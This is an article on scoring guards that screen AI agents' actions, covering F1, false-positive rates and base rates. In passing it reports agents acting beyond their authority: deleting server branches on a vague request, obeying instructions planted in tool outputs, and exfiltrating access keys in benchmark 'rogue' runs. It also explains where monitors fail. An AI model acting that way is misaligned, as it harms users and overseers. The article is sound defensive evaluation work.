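# F1 scores and false-positive-rate targets for guards that screen AI agents' actions

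## What an action guard does and how its errors are counted

An action guard is a model or a set of rules, separate from an AI agent, that labels the agent's actions or whole runs as harmful or benign. Developers put guards around agents that can delete files, send messages or spend money. A guard can fail by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one. Researchers count both kinds of failure on labelled test cases and calculate scores from the counts. Papers often rank guards by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Some also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the guard flags.

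### Agents, tool calls and the place of the guard

Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and changes things outside the conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. The language model inside an agent can't do these things alone, so developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, through code that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding.

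A tool call is the model's request to use one of those tools. It is a structured message that names the tool and fills in its inputs, such as the address and text for an email tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own and that other software runs the operation and passes the result back. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same process, in which the application sends the model a request and a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, and returns the output so that the model can continue. A step is one action of this kind, usually one tool call. A trajectory is the whole record of a run, with its requests, steps and tool outputs.

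A guard can check an agent's action before it runs. In *StepGuard* (2026), by Zheng, Li and colleagues, the guard receives the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the history of earlier actions and results, and the candidate action. A verdict of "unsafe" at this point can still prevent the harm. A guard can also check the completed trajectory at the end of the run. By then it can't prevent a deletion, but it can find one for an auditor, and it has the advantage that the outcome of the run is available. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to do both checks. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers completed trajectories and classifies a trajectory as unsafe if at least one step in it is unsafe.

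Some systems abort the whole run when the guard flags an action. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the guard's analysis back to the agent, which can then revise the step and continue the user's task. A false alarm loses all the run's work in the first case but only a few seconds in the second.

### Judging an action instead of a text

Chat moderation is older than action guarding, but both take in text and output a label. A chat moderator decides whether a message is harmful in itself. That works reasonably well for chatbots because, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out, a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, and its run may contain no objectionable sentences.

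*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about the guard in its coding agent, gives an example from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a software project, and programmers keep copies of their branches both on their own machines and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete those. A chat moderator would find little to object to, because the request is polite and programmers type such commands every week. Anthropic says the guard should still block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

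If the user had written "delete every branch on the server whose name starts with old-", and the agent had issued the same command for exactly those branches, the action would have been benign. The real action was harmful because the command did not match what the user had authorised, and a guard cannot tell that from the command alone.

Anthropic designed its guard around that relation. The guard receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the guard to approve an action, and tool outputs, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Most actions never reach the guard, because read-only operations and edits inside the user's project pass automatically. In most of the misses that the company examined, the guard had recognised the dangerous operation but accepted weak evidence that the user had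 consented to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history.

Tests confirm that chat moderation transfers badly to agents' actions. Mou and colleagues ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a chat-moderation model from Meta, on recorded agent steps. When a user had openly asked for something malicious, the model flagged 81 percent of the steps counted as unsafe. In another set, an attacker had planted the bad instruction in a tool's output, which is known as prompt injection, and the agent carried it out with ordinary tools such as email. The model flagged 22 percent of the unsafe steps in that set. In the first set, the harm is visible in the words of the request, which is what a chat moderator is trained to look for.

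### Four outcomes in 1,000 actions

Each verdict of a guard has one of four outcomes. An alarm is called a "positive", like a medical test result that shows a disease. A harmful action that the guard flags is a true positive (TP), and a benign action that it flags is a false positive (FP). A benign action that the guard lets through is a true negative (TN), and a harmful action that it lets through is a false negative (FN). Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix.

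The matrix below is invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard checks each one.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 90 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 100 |
| Benign action | 45 (FP) | 855 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.945

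A guard that never flags anything is useless, but it would still score 0.90 accuracy here, because it gets the 900 benign actions right and only the 100 harmful ones wrong. This happens with real guards. Mou and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard, another chat-moderation model, on 1,220 recorded steps, 868 of them safe. When they treated its middle verdict, "controversial", as safe, it caught none of the 352 unsafe steps and still scored 71.15 percent accuracy. That is the share of steps that were safe (868 / 1,220), so the model had flagged nothing.

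Recall (R) is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 0.90

The false-negative rate is the remainder, 1 − R, or 0.10 here. Some papers report that figure instead, and it carries the same information.

The false-positive rate (FPR, or f in formulas) is the share of benign cases that the guard flags:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 0.05

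Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 135 = 0.667

Readers easily mix up the last two, since the same 45 false alarms appear in both. The false-positive rate divides them by the 900 benign actions, and precision sets them against the 90 correct alarms. So this guard disturbs only one benign action in twenty, and yet one alarm in three is false. A user whose agent keeps stopping mostly feels the false-positive rate. A security analyst who has to read through the alarms mostly feels the precision. (Precision also depends on how many of the 1,000 actions were harmful to begin with, and F1 inherits that dependence.)

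F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90) = 0.766

The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of precision is (TP + FP) / TP and the reciprocal of recall is (TP + FN) / TP, so their sum is (2TP + FP + FN) / TP. That gives a version of F1 in plain counts:

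F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 / (180 + 45 + 10) = 180 / 235 = 0.766

An ordinary average of precision and recall would give 0.783, almost the same as the F1. The two averages differ more when either precision or recall is high and the other is low. *AgentDoG* reports that LlamaGuard3-8B has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 6.8 percent on one test set, so every alarm was right, but the guard missed over nine in ten harmful runs. The ordinary average of those figures is 53.4 percent (arithmetic). The F1 is 12.7 percent, which describes the guard's performance much more fairly.

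All of the above treats the harmful class as positive. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard that checks agents as they run, states this convention beside its formulas. It is worth looking for, because the choice of positive class changes F1. If the benign class in the invented matrix were treated as positive, the same verdicts would give an F1 of 1,710 / 1,765, or 0.97.

### From a test set to a published score

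To test a guard, researchers usually label a set of recorded steps or trajectories, run every guard on them, and compare the verdicts with the labels. In *SafePred* (2026), for instance, each guard marks every step of recorded web-agent runs as safe or unsafe. *EMBGuard* (2026), which covers embodied agents, also treats each step as a separate case and totals the four outcomes across all steps, whereas *DreamGuard* counts a whole trajectory as one case. Much of the work is labeling. *AgentDoG* uses ATBench, a set of 500 synthetic trajectories, half of them safe and half unsafe. Four language models voted on each trajectory, then people reviewed all 227 on which the models disagreed and spot-checked a fifth of the rest. Researchers report the test results in a table with a row for each guard and a column for each score.

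Papers report different metrics. *AgentDoG* reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, while Mou and colleagues omit precision, and *SafePred* compares guards on accuracy and false-positive rate. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work and a false-negative rate of 17 percent on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Because these two rates come from separate datasets, calculating precision or F1 from them requires choosing a ratio of harmful to benign actions.

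A reader can calculate a guard's error counts if the paper reports enough metrics and the size of the test set. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *AgentDoG* has a recall of 95.6 percent, a precision of 90.5 percent and an F1 of 93.0 percent on ATBench. These figures imply that it flagged 239 of the 250 unsafe trajectories and 25 of the 250 safe ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 10 percent, which the table does not report.

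The abstract of *AgentDoG* describes its guards' performance as state of the art. Seven months later, Zheng and colleagues published a comparison in which the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG model scores an F1 of 68.8 percent on a benchmark with the same name as the one in *AgentDoG*, ATBench. Both results may be correct, since a revised test set, a different prompt or a different scoring rule could each explain the difference. But readers who saw only one of the two tables would form very different views of the guard depending on which one they saw.

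An abstract usually reports less than a table does. If an abstract says "F1 = 0.90, state of the art", a reader can use the formula to calculate only the ratio of total errors (false positives plus false negatives) to true positives, which is two ninths. The guard made two errors for every nine harmful cases it caught, but those errors might all be missed harm or all be false alarms. "State of the art" means that other guards scored lower on a selected test set.

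## What F1 rewards and what it ignores

A guard's F1 rises with every harmful case it catches and falls with every miss and every false alarm. Benign cases it correctly lets through (true negatives) don't affect the score, because the formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), has no term for them. F1 comes from document search, where leaving out true negatives made sense.

### A measure for search results

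The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen set out the idea behind F1 in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*. He compared two sets, the documents that are relevant to a query and the documents that the search returns. In a perfect search the two sets are identical. To measure how far a real search falls short, he counted the documents that belong to only one of the sets and divided by the combined size of both:

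E = (FP + FN) / (relevant documents + returned documents)

E stands for effectiveness, although a lower value is better. There are TP + FN relevant documents and TP + FP returned documents, so 1 − E equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1.

Suppose a library holds a million documents, 50 of them relevant to a query, and a search returns 60 documents, 40 of them relevant. Then E is 30 / 110, or 0.27, and F1 is 0.73. The 999,930 documents that are neither relevant nor returned are true negatives. The person searching has no interest in them, but they dominate any score that includes them. This search has an accuracy of 99.997 percent, and a search that returned nothing would have an accuracy of 99.995 percent.

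Some researchers in Van Rijsbergen's field paired recall with "fallout" instead of precision. Fallout is the false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant documents that a search returns (0.002 percent in the library example). Van Rijsbergen objected that in a large collection, fallout is roughly the number of irrelevant documents returned divided by the size of the collection. Since that size is the same for every search method being compared, it can be ignored, and precision works just as well. He said the set comparison alone was not enough to justify this particular measure, and he then derived a more general one from the mathematical theory of measurement.

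The F-measure got its name later, apparently by accident. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the name to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text. It reports a recollection that someone there took the letter F from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

The general version, F-beta, has a weight β for how many times more important recall is than precision:

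F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In counts, F-beta is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP), so a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm, and true negatives are ignored whatever the value of β. The guard from the invented matrix of 1,000 actions, with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 45 false alarms, has an F1 of 0.766. With β = 2, a miss counts as much as four false alarms, and the score rises to 0.841. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.703. F1 is the case β = 1, in which one missed deletion of a database counts the same as one needless interruption. Few developers would choose that weighting, but most papers that use F-beta on data with few positive cases keep β = 1, according to a 2016 survey that Christen and colleagues cite.

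### Letting benign actions through

Most of an agent's actions in ordinary use are harmless, so most of a guard's correct verdicts are true negatives, which F1 does not count. Each true negative allows a step that the user's task needed.

The guard in the invented matrix would have the same F1, 0.766, whether its 45 false alarms came from 900 benign actions, 90,000 or only 45. With 900, as in the matrix, it stops one benign action in twenty. With 90,000, it would stop one in 2,000, and users would hardly notice. With 45, it would stop all of them. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, makes the general point that true negatives can grow from zero to nearly the whole dataset without changing precision, recall or F.

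Powers reports and rejects a reply to this criticism. On a fixed test set, the number of benign cases is also fixed, so every lost true negative is a new false positive, which lowers F1. Powers answers that the true negatives then count only indirectly, and that the argument fails when a system has no true positives. The reply still seems right for two guards that take the same test, since F1 does respond to their false alarms. But a reader can't work out how many benign cases a guard stopped from F1 alone, without the recall and the label counts.

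With those in hand the calculation is short. The bottom of the F1 fraction is the number of harmful cases plus the number of flagged cases, and TP is recall times the number of harmful cases. So:

flagged cases = 2TP / F1 − harmful cases

false-positive rate = (flagged cases − TP) / benign cases

### Calling the benign class positive

As the invented matrix showed, F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Powers gives the example of software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90 percent of the time and a verb the rest. A program that always answers "noun" has 100 percent recall and 90 percent precision for nouns, which gives an F1 of 0.947. For verbs, the same program has an F1 of zero because it never finds one. Powers says that developers raised their F-scores this way, by making their systems guess. OpenML's *f_measure*, a reference page on a platform for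 sharing machine-learning results, tells users to label the measure with the class it belongs to.

Macro-F1 is one way to avoid choosing which class counts as positive. It is the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the benign class, so swapping the two doesn't change it. It also takes true negatives into account, because they are the correct answers for the benign class. The guard in the invented matrix has an F1 of 0.766 for harmful actions and 0.969 for benign ones, and a macro-F1 of 0.867. A paper could label any of the three "F1", and a macro-F1 from one table can't be compared directly with a single-class F1 from another.

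Powers also objects to macro-F1. Recall is a fraction of the actual members of a class, while precision is a fraction of the predicted members. Because an F-score mixes the two, he argues that there is no proper population to average over. This is a fair criticism of what the number means, but for guards, macro-F1 has a practical advantage over F1 that appears when both are compared with guessing.

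### Other objections, and some replies

Hand and Christen raised a different problem in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*. Data linkage, or record linkage, means finding the entries in two databases that refer to the same person. As *Privacy-preserving Deep Learning based Record Linkage* (2022) restates the objection, the relative importance of precision and recall in the F-measure depends on how many matches a system predicts. Some algebra makes this visible. F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which recall has the weight

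harmful cases / (harmful cases + flagged cases)

and precision has the rest. The guard in the invented matrix flagged 135 actions when 100 were harmful, so recall had a weight of 100 / 235, or 0.43. A more hesitant guard that flagged 25 of the same actions would have a weight of 0.80 on recall. An evaluator who ranks both by F1 is therefore holding them to different standards, and the guards' own behaviour sets the standards. How much a miss matters relative to a false alarm should depend on what the agent can break.

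Christen and colleagues write that the harmonic mean has little theoretical justification, and that many papers either give no reason for using the F-measure or justify it only by its use in earlier work.

Critics of F1 have also proposed a version that is easier to interpret. In *F∗*, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) use F1 / (2 − F1), which equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). For the invented guard this is 90 / 145, or 0.62, so 62 percent of the actions that were harmful or flagged were both. This answers the complaint that F1 has no plain meaning, but the other complaints still apply because the new score ranks guards in exactly the same order as F1.

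The better defence of F1 is that some problems have only one class of interest. Powers concedes that the F-measure is "not unreasonable" there, and Christen and colleagues give the example of screening for cancer, where the healthy majority would dominate a measure such as the error rate. The same defence applies to a guard that searches a month of logs for incidents. An analyst reads the flagged runs and nobody is waiting for the others, so precision and recall cover most of what the analyst cares about. It is weaker for a guard that can block actions, because somebody is waiting for every benign action to go through. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, argue for matching the measure to the problem, which means treating log search and blocking as separate problems even if the same model handles both.

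Powers prefers informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is zero for a guard that flags everything or nothing, and zero on average for one that flips a coin. It gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false-positive rate, however rare harm is. Powers recommends it when nothing more is known about how bad each kind of error is. Here it is most useful for checking whether a guard tells harmful cases from benign ones at all.

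### The score for flagging everything

The program that always answers "noun" has a counterpart among guards, one that labels every case harmful. Let π be the harm rate, the share of cases in the test set that are harmful. Out of N cases, the flag-everything guard has πN true positives, (1 − π)N false positives and no misses. Therefore:

F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

Powers gives this guard's F1 as π in an aside, but π is its precision. On a test set that is half harmful, the guard's F1 is 0.667.

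A guard that doesn't look at the cases can expect its highest F1 by flagging everything. If it flags a random share q of the cases, it has, on average, a recall of q and a precision of π, so its F1 is about 2πq / (π + q). That grows with q and reaches its maximum when q is 1. Powers's *Evaluation* (2020) lists the neglect of chance-level performance among the biases of precision, recall and the F-measure.

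*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tests a guard called TACIT on six benchmarks of recorded agent runs and reports their label counts. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Benchmark | Harmful | All cases | Harm rate | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 301 | 571 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ASSEBench | 1,215 | 2,293 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ATBench | 497 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
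| TraceSafe | 1,080 | 2,250 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 534 | 1,298 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| AgentDojo | 369 | 2,075 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

So an F1 of 0.60 is worse than guessing on R-Judge and twice as good as guessing on AgentDojo. The harm rates reflect how researchers put the sets together. The makers of TraceSafe edited benign runs to make them harmful, which produces roughly equal numbers. AgentDojo supplies tasks and attacks without labelled runs, so Jiao and Anderson ran two small open models on it, with and without a planted instruction, and labelled a run harmful if the agent carried the instruction out. Most of the time it didn't, or there was nothing planted. A more gullible agent would have raised the harm rate and the baseline along with it. (ATBench here has 1,000 trajectories, twice as many as the version in the *AgentDoG* paper.)

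Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1 to account for class imbalance. A guard that flags everything scores zero on the benign class, so its macro-F1 is half the figure in the last column, 0.35 on R-Judge and 0.15 on AgentDojo. The best guesser under macro-F1 flags cases at random at the harm rate, π. Its F1 is then π for the harmful class and 1 − π for the benign class, so its macro-F1 is 0.5 for any harm rate. The practical advantage of macro-F1 is that a reader can compare a score with 0.5 without knowing the label counts. In their table, the chat moderator Qwen3Guard-4B scores 0.449 on AgentDojo, about the same as a guard that never flags anything.

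### The BraveGuard results

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, trained three guards to judge complete runs of agents that operate a computer. They collected attack ideas from research papers, turned them into tasks, let an agent attempt the tasks, and used the labelled runs as training data. Their main test used AgentHazard-Strongest, a benchmark for harmful behaviour in such agents. They ran its tasks with four models driving the agent and had every guard judge the same recordings.

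The paper gives accuracy, recall and F1 without label counts, but the counts can be worked out from the percentages. On the runs driven by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 as the guard has an accuracy of 74.14 percent, or 195 of 263 runs classified correctly, and a recall of 85.13 percent, or 166 of 195 positives caught. Nearly all the other figures also fit 263 runs per agent. Everything in this table except the two columns of guards' F1 scores is calculated.

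| Model driving the agent | Harmful runs of 263 | F1, flagging everything | F1, GPT-5.4 as guard | F1, best BraveGuard model | Benign runs that the best BraveGuard model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 195 | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.892 | 26 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.873 | 13 of 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 244 | 0.963 | 0.913 | 0.949 | 5 of 19 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 227 | 0.927 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 5 of 36 |

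With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, flagging everything beats every guard in the paper on F1. The best guard could tell harmful runs from benign ones, catching 225 of the 244 harmful runs and letting 14 of the 19 benign runs through. But it made 24 errors, while flagging everything makes only 19. Flagging everything also has higher accuracy, at 92.8 percent to the guard's 90.9. The guard does better on macro-F1, scoring 0.74 to the baseline's 0.48.

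GPT-5.4 falls below the baseline for all four agents. On the GPT-5.5 runs it made 68 errors, the same as the number of benign runs, so flagging every run would have been just as accurate. It still did some useful sorting, since it let 29 of the 68 benign runs through.

The Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs show more clearly how little false alarms can affect F1. GPT-5.4 and the best BraveGuard model each caught 155 of the 187 harmful runs, but GPT-5.4 flagged half of the benign runs, while the BraveGuard model flagged 17 percent. The two guards would be very different to work with, yet their F1 scores are less than six points apart.

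Feng and colleagues lead with accuracy in their abstract. On the GPT-5.5 runs, average accuracy rises from 38.79 percent for off-the-shelf guards, which miss most harmful runs, to 82.38 percent for the three BraveGuard models. A guard that flagged every run would have scored 74.14 percent, so about 35 of the 44 points gained only bring the guards up to that level. The BraveGuard models do look like the best guards in this comparison, since for each agent the best of them matches or beats GPT-5.4 on recall with far fewer false alarms. But more than 70 percent of the runs are harmful for all four agents, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge from either accuracy or F1.

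In an appendix Feng and colleagues test one BraveGuard model on R-Judge, whose harm rate is close to a half. The false-positive rates below are arithmetic, from the formula given earlier and Jiao and Anderson's counts. (Feng and colleagues count 569 records where Jiao and Anderson count 571, which hardly matters here.)

| Guard on R-Judge | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraveGuard-Qwen3-Guard-8B | 0.697 | 91% | 79% |
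| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.695 | 100% | 98% |
| Flagging everything | 0.690 | 100% | 100% |
| NemoGuard | 0.485 | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.090 | 6% | 19% |

BraveGuard has the highest F1 and the highest accuracy, 57.8 percent, and Feng and colleagues conclude that it "transfers effectively" to this kind of record. That conclusion is hard to accept because BraveGuard stopped about 212 of 270 harmless runs, and its F1 is less than one point above the baseline. NemoGuard is more than 20 points behind on F1, but its informedness is about 11 points, against about 12 for BraveGuard, so the two are nearly equal at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. BraveGuard flags many more runs of both kinds, which raises its F1 because half the test cases are harmful.

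On ASSE-Safety, one of the two parts of ASSEBench, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct has a higher F1 than BraveGuard, 0.706 to 0.682, although BraveGuard is plainly the better guard. The published accuracy, recall and F1 together imply that Llama flagged 97 percent of the benign records and BraveGuard 28 percent. They also imply a harm rate of about 55 percent, at which a guard that flagged every record would score 0.707, higher than both. Feng and colleagues noticed the problem and point to accuracy, where BraveGuard leads by 67.4 percent to 55.2. They remark that a model can reach very high recall by over-predicting the unsafe label.

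Llama3.1-8B-Instruct flagged almost every trajectory in the 500-trajectory version of ATBench, including all 250 safe ones and 248 of the 250 unsafe ones. Its F1 of 0.663 is still higher than that of six other models in the table. One of them, QwQ-32B, raised five false alarms but caught only 70 unsafe trajectories, for an F1 of 0.431. BraveGuard's printed F1 of 86.1 differs slightly from the 87.5 implied by its accuracy of 86.4 percent and recall of 95.2 percent. Both values are below those of the two AgentDoG guards in the table, which scored 88.4 and 88.8.

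## How the share of harmful cases changes F1

If a guard catches some harm and raises some false alarms, its F1 rises with the share of harmful cases in the test set. This includes a guard that flags everything. A guard whose error rates on harmful and harmless cases stay the same can score 0.95 on one test set and 0.25 on another.

### A formula for F1 at any harm rate

In a set of N cases with harm rate π, a guard with recall R and false-positive rate f produces these counts:

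harmful cases = πN

true positives = πRN

false positives = (1 − π)fN

These counts go into 2TP / (harmful cases + flagged cases), and N cancels out:

F1 = 2πR / (π + πR + (1 − π)f) = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f)

In the invented matrix of 1,000 actions, π is 0.10, R is 0.90 and f is 0.05, so F1 is 0.18 / (0.19 + 0.045), or 0.766 as before. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives an equivalent formula from sensitivity and specificity, the medical names for recall and one minus the false-positive rate.

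R and f belong to the guard. Each is a share of one class, so adding benign cases of the same kind to the set leaves R alone and, apart from chance, leaves f alone too. The harm rate π belongs to the test set, and whoever assembled the set decided it. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π shows how it acts:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f × (1 − π) / π)

The fraction (1 − π) / π is the number of benign cases for each harmful one. It is 1 in a balanced set, 99 at a harm rate of 1 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. In the F1 formula it only multiplies f, so a guard that never raises a false alarm has the same F1 at every harm rate. For any other guard, the number of false alarms per harmful case increases as harm gets rarer. Once harm is much rarer than false alarms, F1 is close to 2πR / f and precision is close to half of that, so a tenfold drop in the harm rate cuts both about tenfold. *Reasoning-Enhanced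 Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) gives the same limit for precision in predicting events such as cardiac arrests in hospital.

### The StepShield judge at four harm rates

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent runs, built mainly to test how early a guard raises its alarm. Language models wrote the runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, such as an agent copying access keys to an outside server during a data migration. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. Each rogue run has a matched clean run in which the agent completes the same task faithfully.

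The benchmark has 1,278 training runs, half of them rogue. Its main test set of 7,935 runs has 639 rogue runs, 639 matched clean runs and 6,657 independently generated benign runs. Another 216 runs, 108 rogue and 108 matched clean, come from incident templates that the researchers kept out of both training and the development of the guards' patterns.

The published error rates come from those 216 runs. One guard is a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, which reads each run step by step. It flagged 103 of the 108 rogue runs (a recall of 0.954) and 6 of the 108 clean ones (a false-positive rate of 0.056). Another guard, which matches the agent's steps against 847 text patterns, has a recall of 0.861 and a false-positive rate of 0.778. The figures below are calculated from these rates.

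| Harm rate | Judge: precision | Judge: F1 | Pattern guard: precision | Pattern guard: F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 8.1% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.089 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The judge's miss rate and false-positive rate are the same in every row. If 100,000 runs include 100 rogue ones, it catches about 95 of them and flags about 5,600 benign runs. When fewer than about 5.5 percent of runs are rogue, most of its flags are false positives. The pattern guard scores close to the flag-everything baseline in every row.

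Felicia and colleagues report the two precision figures at 8.1 percent and correctly conclude that balanced test sets overrate guards with many false alarms. The 8.1 percent is the share of rogue runs in the 7,935-run set, so the researchers fixed it when they decided how many benign runs to generate. They call it realistic and on the low side because published failure rates are higher: 23.9 percent in ToolEmu, 62.5 to 82.2 percent in AgentHarm, and one in three in an industry figure. But ToolEmu and AgentHarm are safety tests that look for risky or harmful behaviour, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Even 8.1 percent seems high for ordinary use, because a company whose agents went rogue in one run out of twelve would probably turn them off before buying a guard.

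The projection also assumes that the judge flags ordinary benign runs as often as matched clean ones. Its false-positive rate comes from 108 matched clean runs, while 91 percent of the benign runs in the 7,935-run set are ordinary. Ordinary runs might be easier to judge because they don't share a task with a rogue run, but the paper's appendix shows how hard this is to guess. On the larger set of 639 matched pairs, the judge's false-positive rate is 36.4 percent instead of 5.6, and the pattern guard's is 18.6 percent instead of 77.8. The judge's recall there is 0.62. Calculated from those rates, its precision at a harmful share of 8.1 percent would be 0.13 instead of 0.60.

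Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in the larger set came from the same templates as the detection patterns, which made them artificially easy for the pattern guard and artificially hard for the judge. This is plausible for the pattern guard, but it is less clear why the templates would make the runs harder for the judge, a language model that never used the patterns. Whatever the reason, using different clean runs changed the judge's false-positive rate by a factor of more than six, which also changes any F1 projected from that rate.

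### What an F1 of 0.90 leaves open

Solving the formula for f gives the false-positive rate that a published F1 implies at a given recall and harm rate:

f = π / (1 − π) × (2R / F1 − 1 − R)

The second bracket is the number of false alarms per harmful case. At an F1 of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95, it is 0.16, or about one false alarm for every six harmful cases. A balanced set has one benign case per harmful case. At a harm rate of 1 percent there are 99, so the false-positive rate must be 99 times lower to reach the same F1 at the same recall.

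| Recall | f at π = 50% | f at π = 8.1% | f at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 0.34% | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.88% | 0.10% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 2.0% | 0.22% |

Every entry in the table is a guard with an F1 of 0.90. On a balanced set, this could be a guard that misses 18 percent of the harmful cases and never disturbs anyone, or one that catches everything and stops more than a fifth of the harmless work. (The lowest possible recall, 0.82, is F1 / (2 − F1), the same expression as the F∗ score of Hand and colleagues.)

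Reading across a row shows how low a guard's false-positive rate must be to keep its F1 score in deployment. A guard with a recall of 0.95 can reach an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced benchmark with a false-positive rate of 16 percent, but it needs a rate of 0.16 percent when only 1 percent of cases are harmful. A small balanced benchmark can't confirm a rate that low. The held-out StepShield set has 108 benign runs, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.9 percent.

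### The same problem in intrusion detection

People who built software to detect break-ins on computer networks faced this problem in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, contrary to what the field had assumed. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

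Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. He supposed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Precision, which he called the Bayesian detection rate, follows from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

| Detection rate (recall) | False-alarm rate (f) | Share of alarms that are real |
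|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Losing nearly a third of the detections lowers precision by eight points. Raising the false-alarm rate to just one in a thousand eliminates almost all of it. If each block of ten records counts as one event, that rate produces about 100 false alarms a day beside two real ones. At that point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

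He compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Some came close to one false alarm in 100,000, but several were between ten and a thousand times worse.

The argument's weak point is its inputs. Axelsson called his base rates subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. He also doubted the false-alarm rates in the largest test of the time, because the testers had introduced new attacks but kept the same kind of background traffic, which may have favored detectors with a narrow definition of normal activity. Both doubts apply to agents. A rate of 2 in 100,000 from a 1999 computer room can't be assumed for a coding assistant, and StepShield's two sets of clean runs show how much background activity affects the results. The arithmetic is not in dispute, and when a guard has to pass thousands of harmless tool calls for each harmful one, even a low false-positive rate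 can make most of its alarms false.

### Precision at a stated base rate

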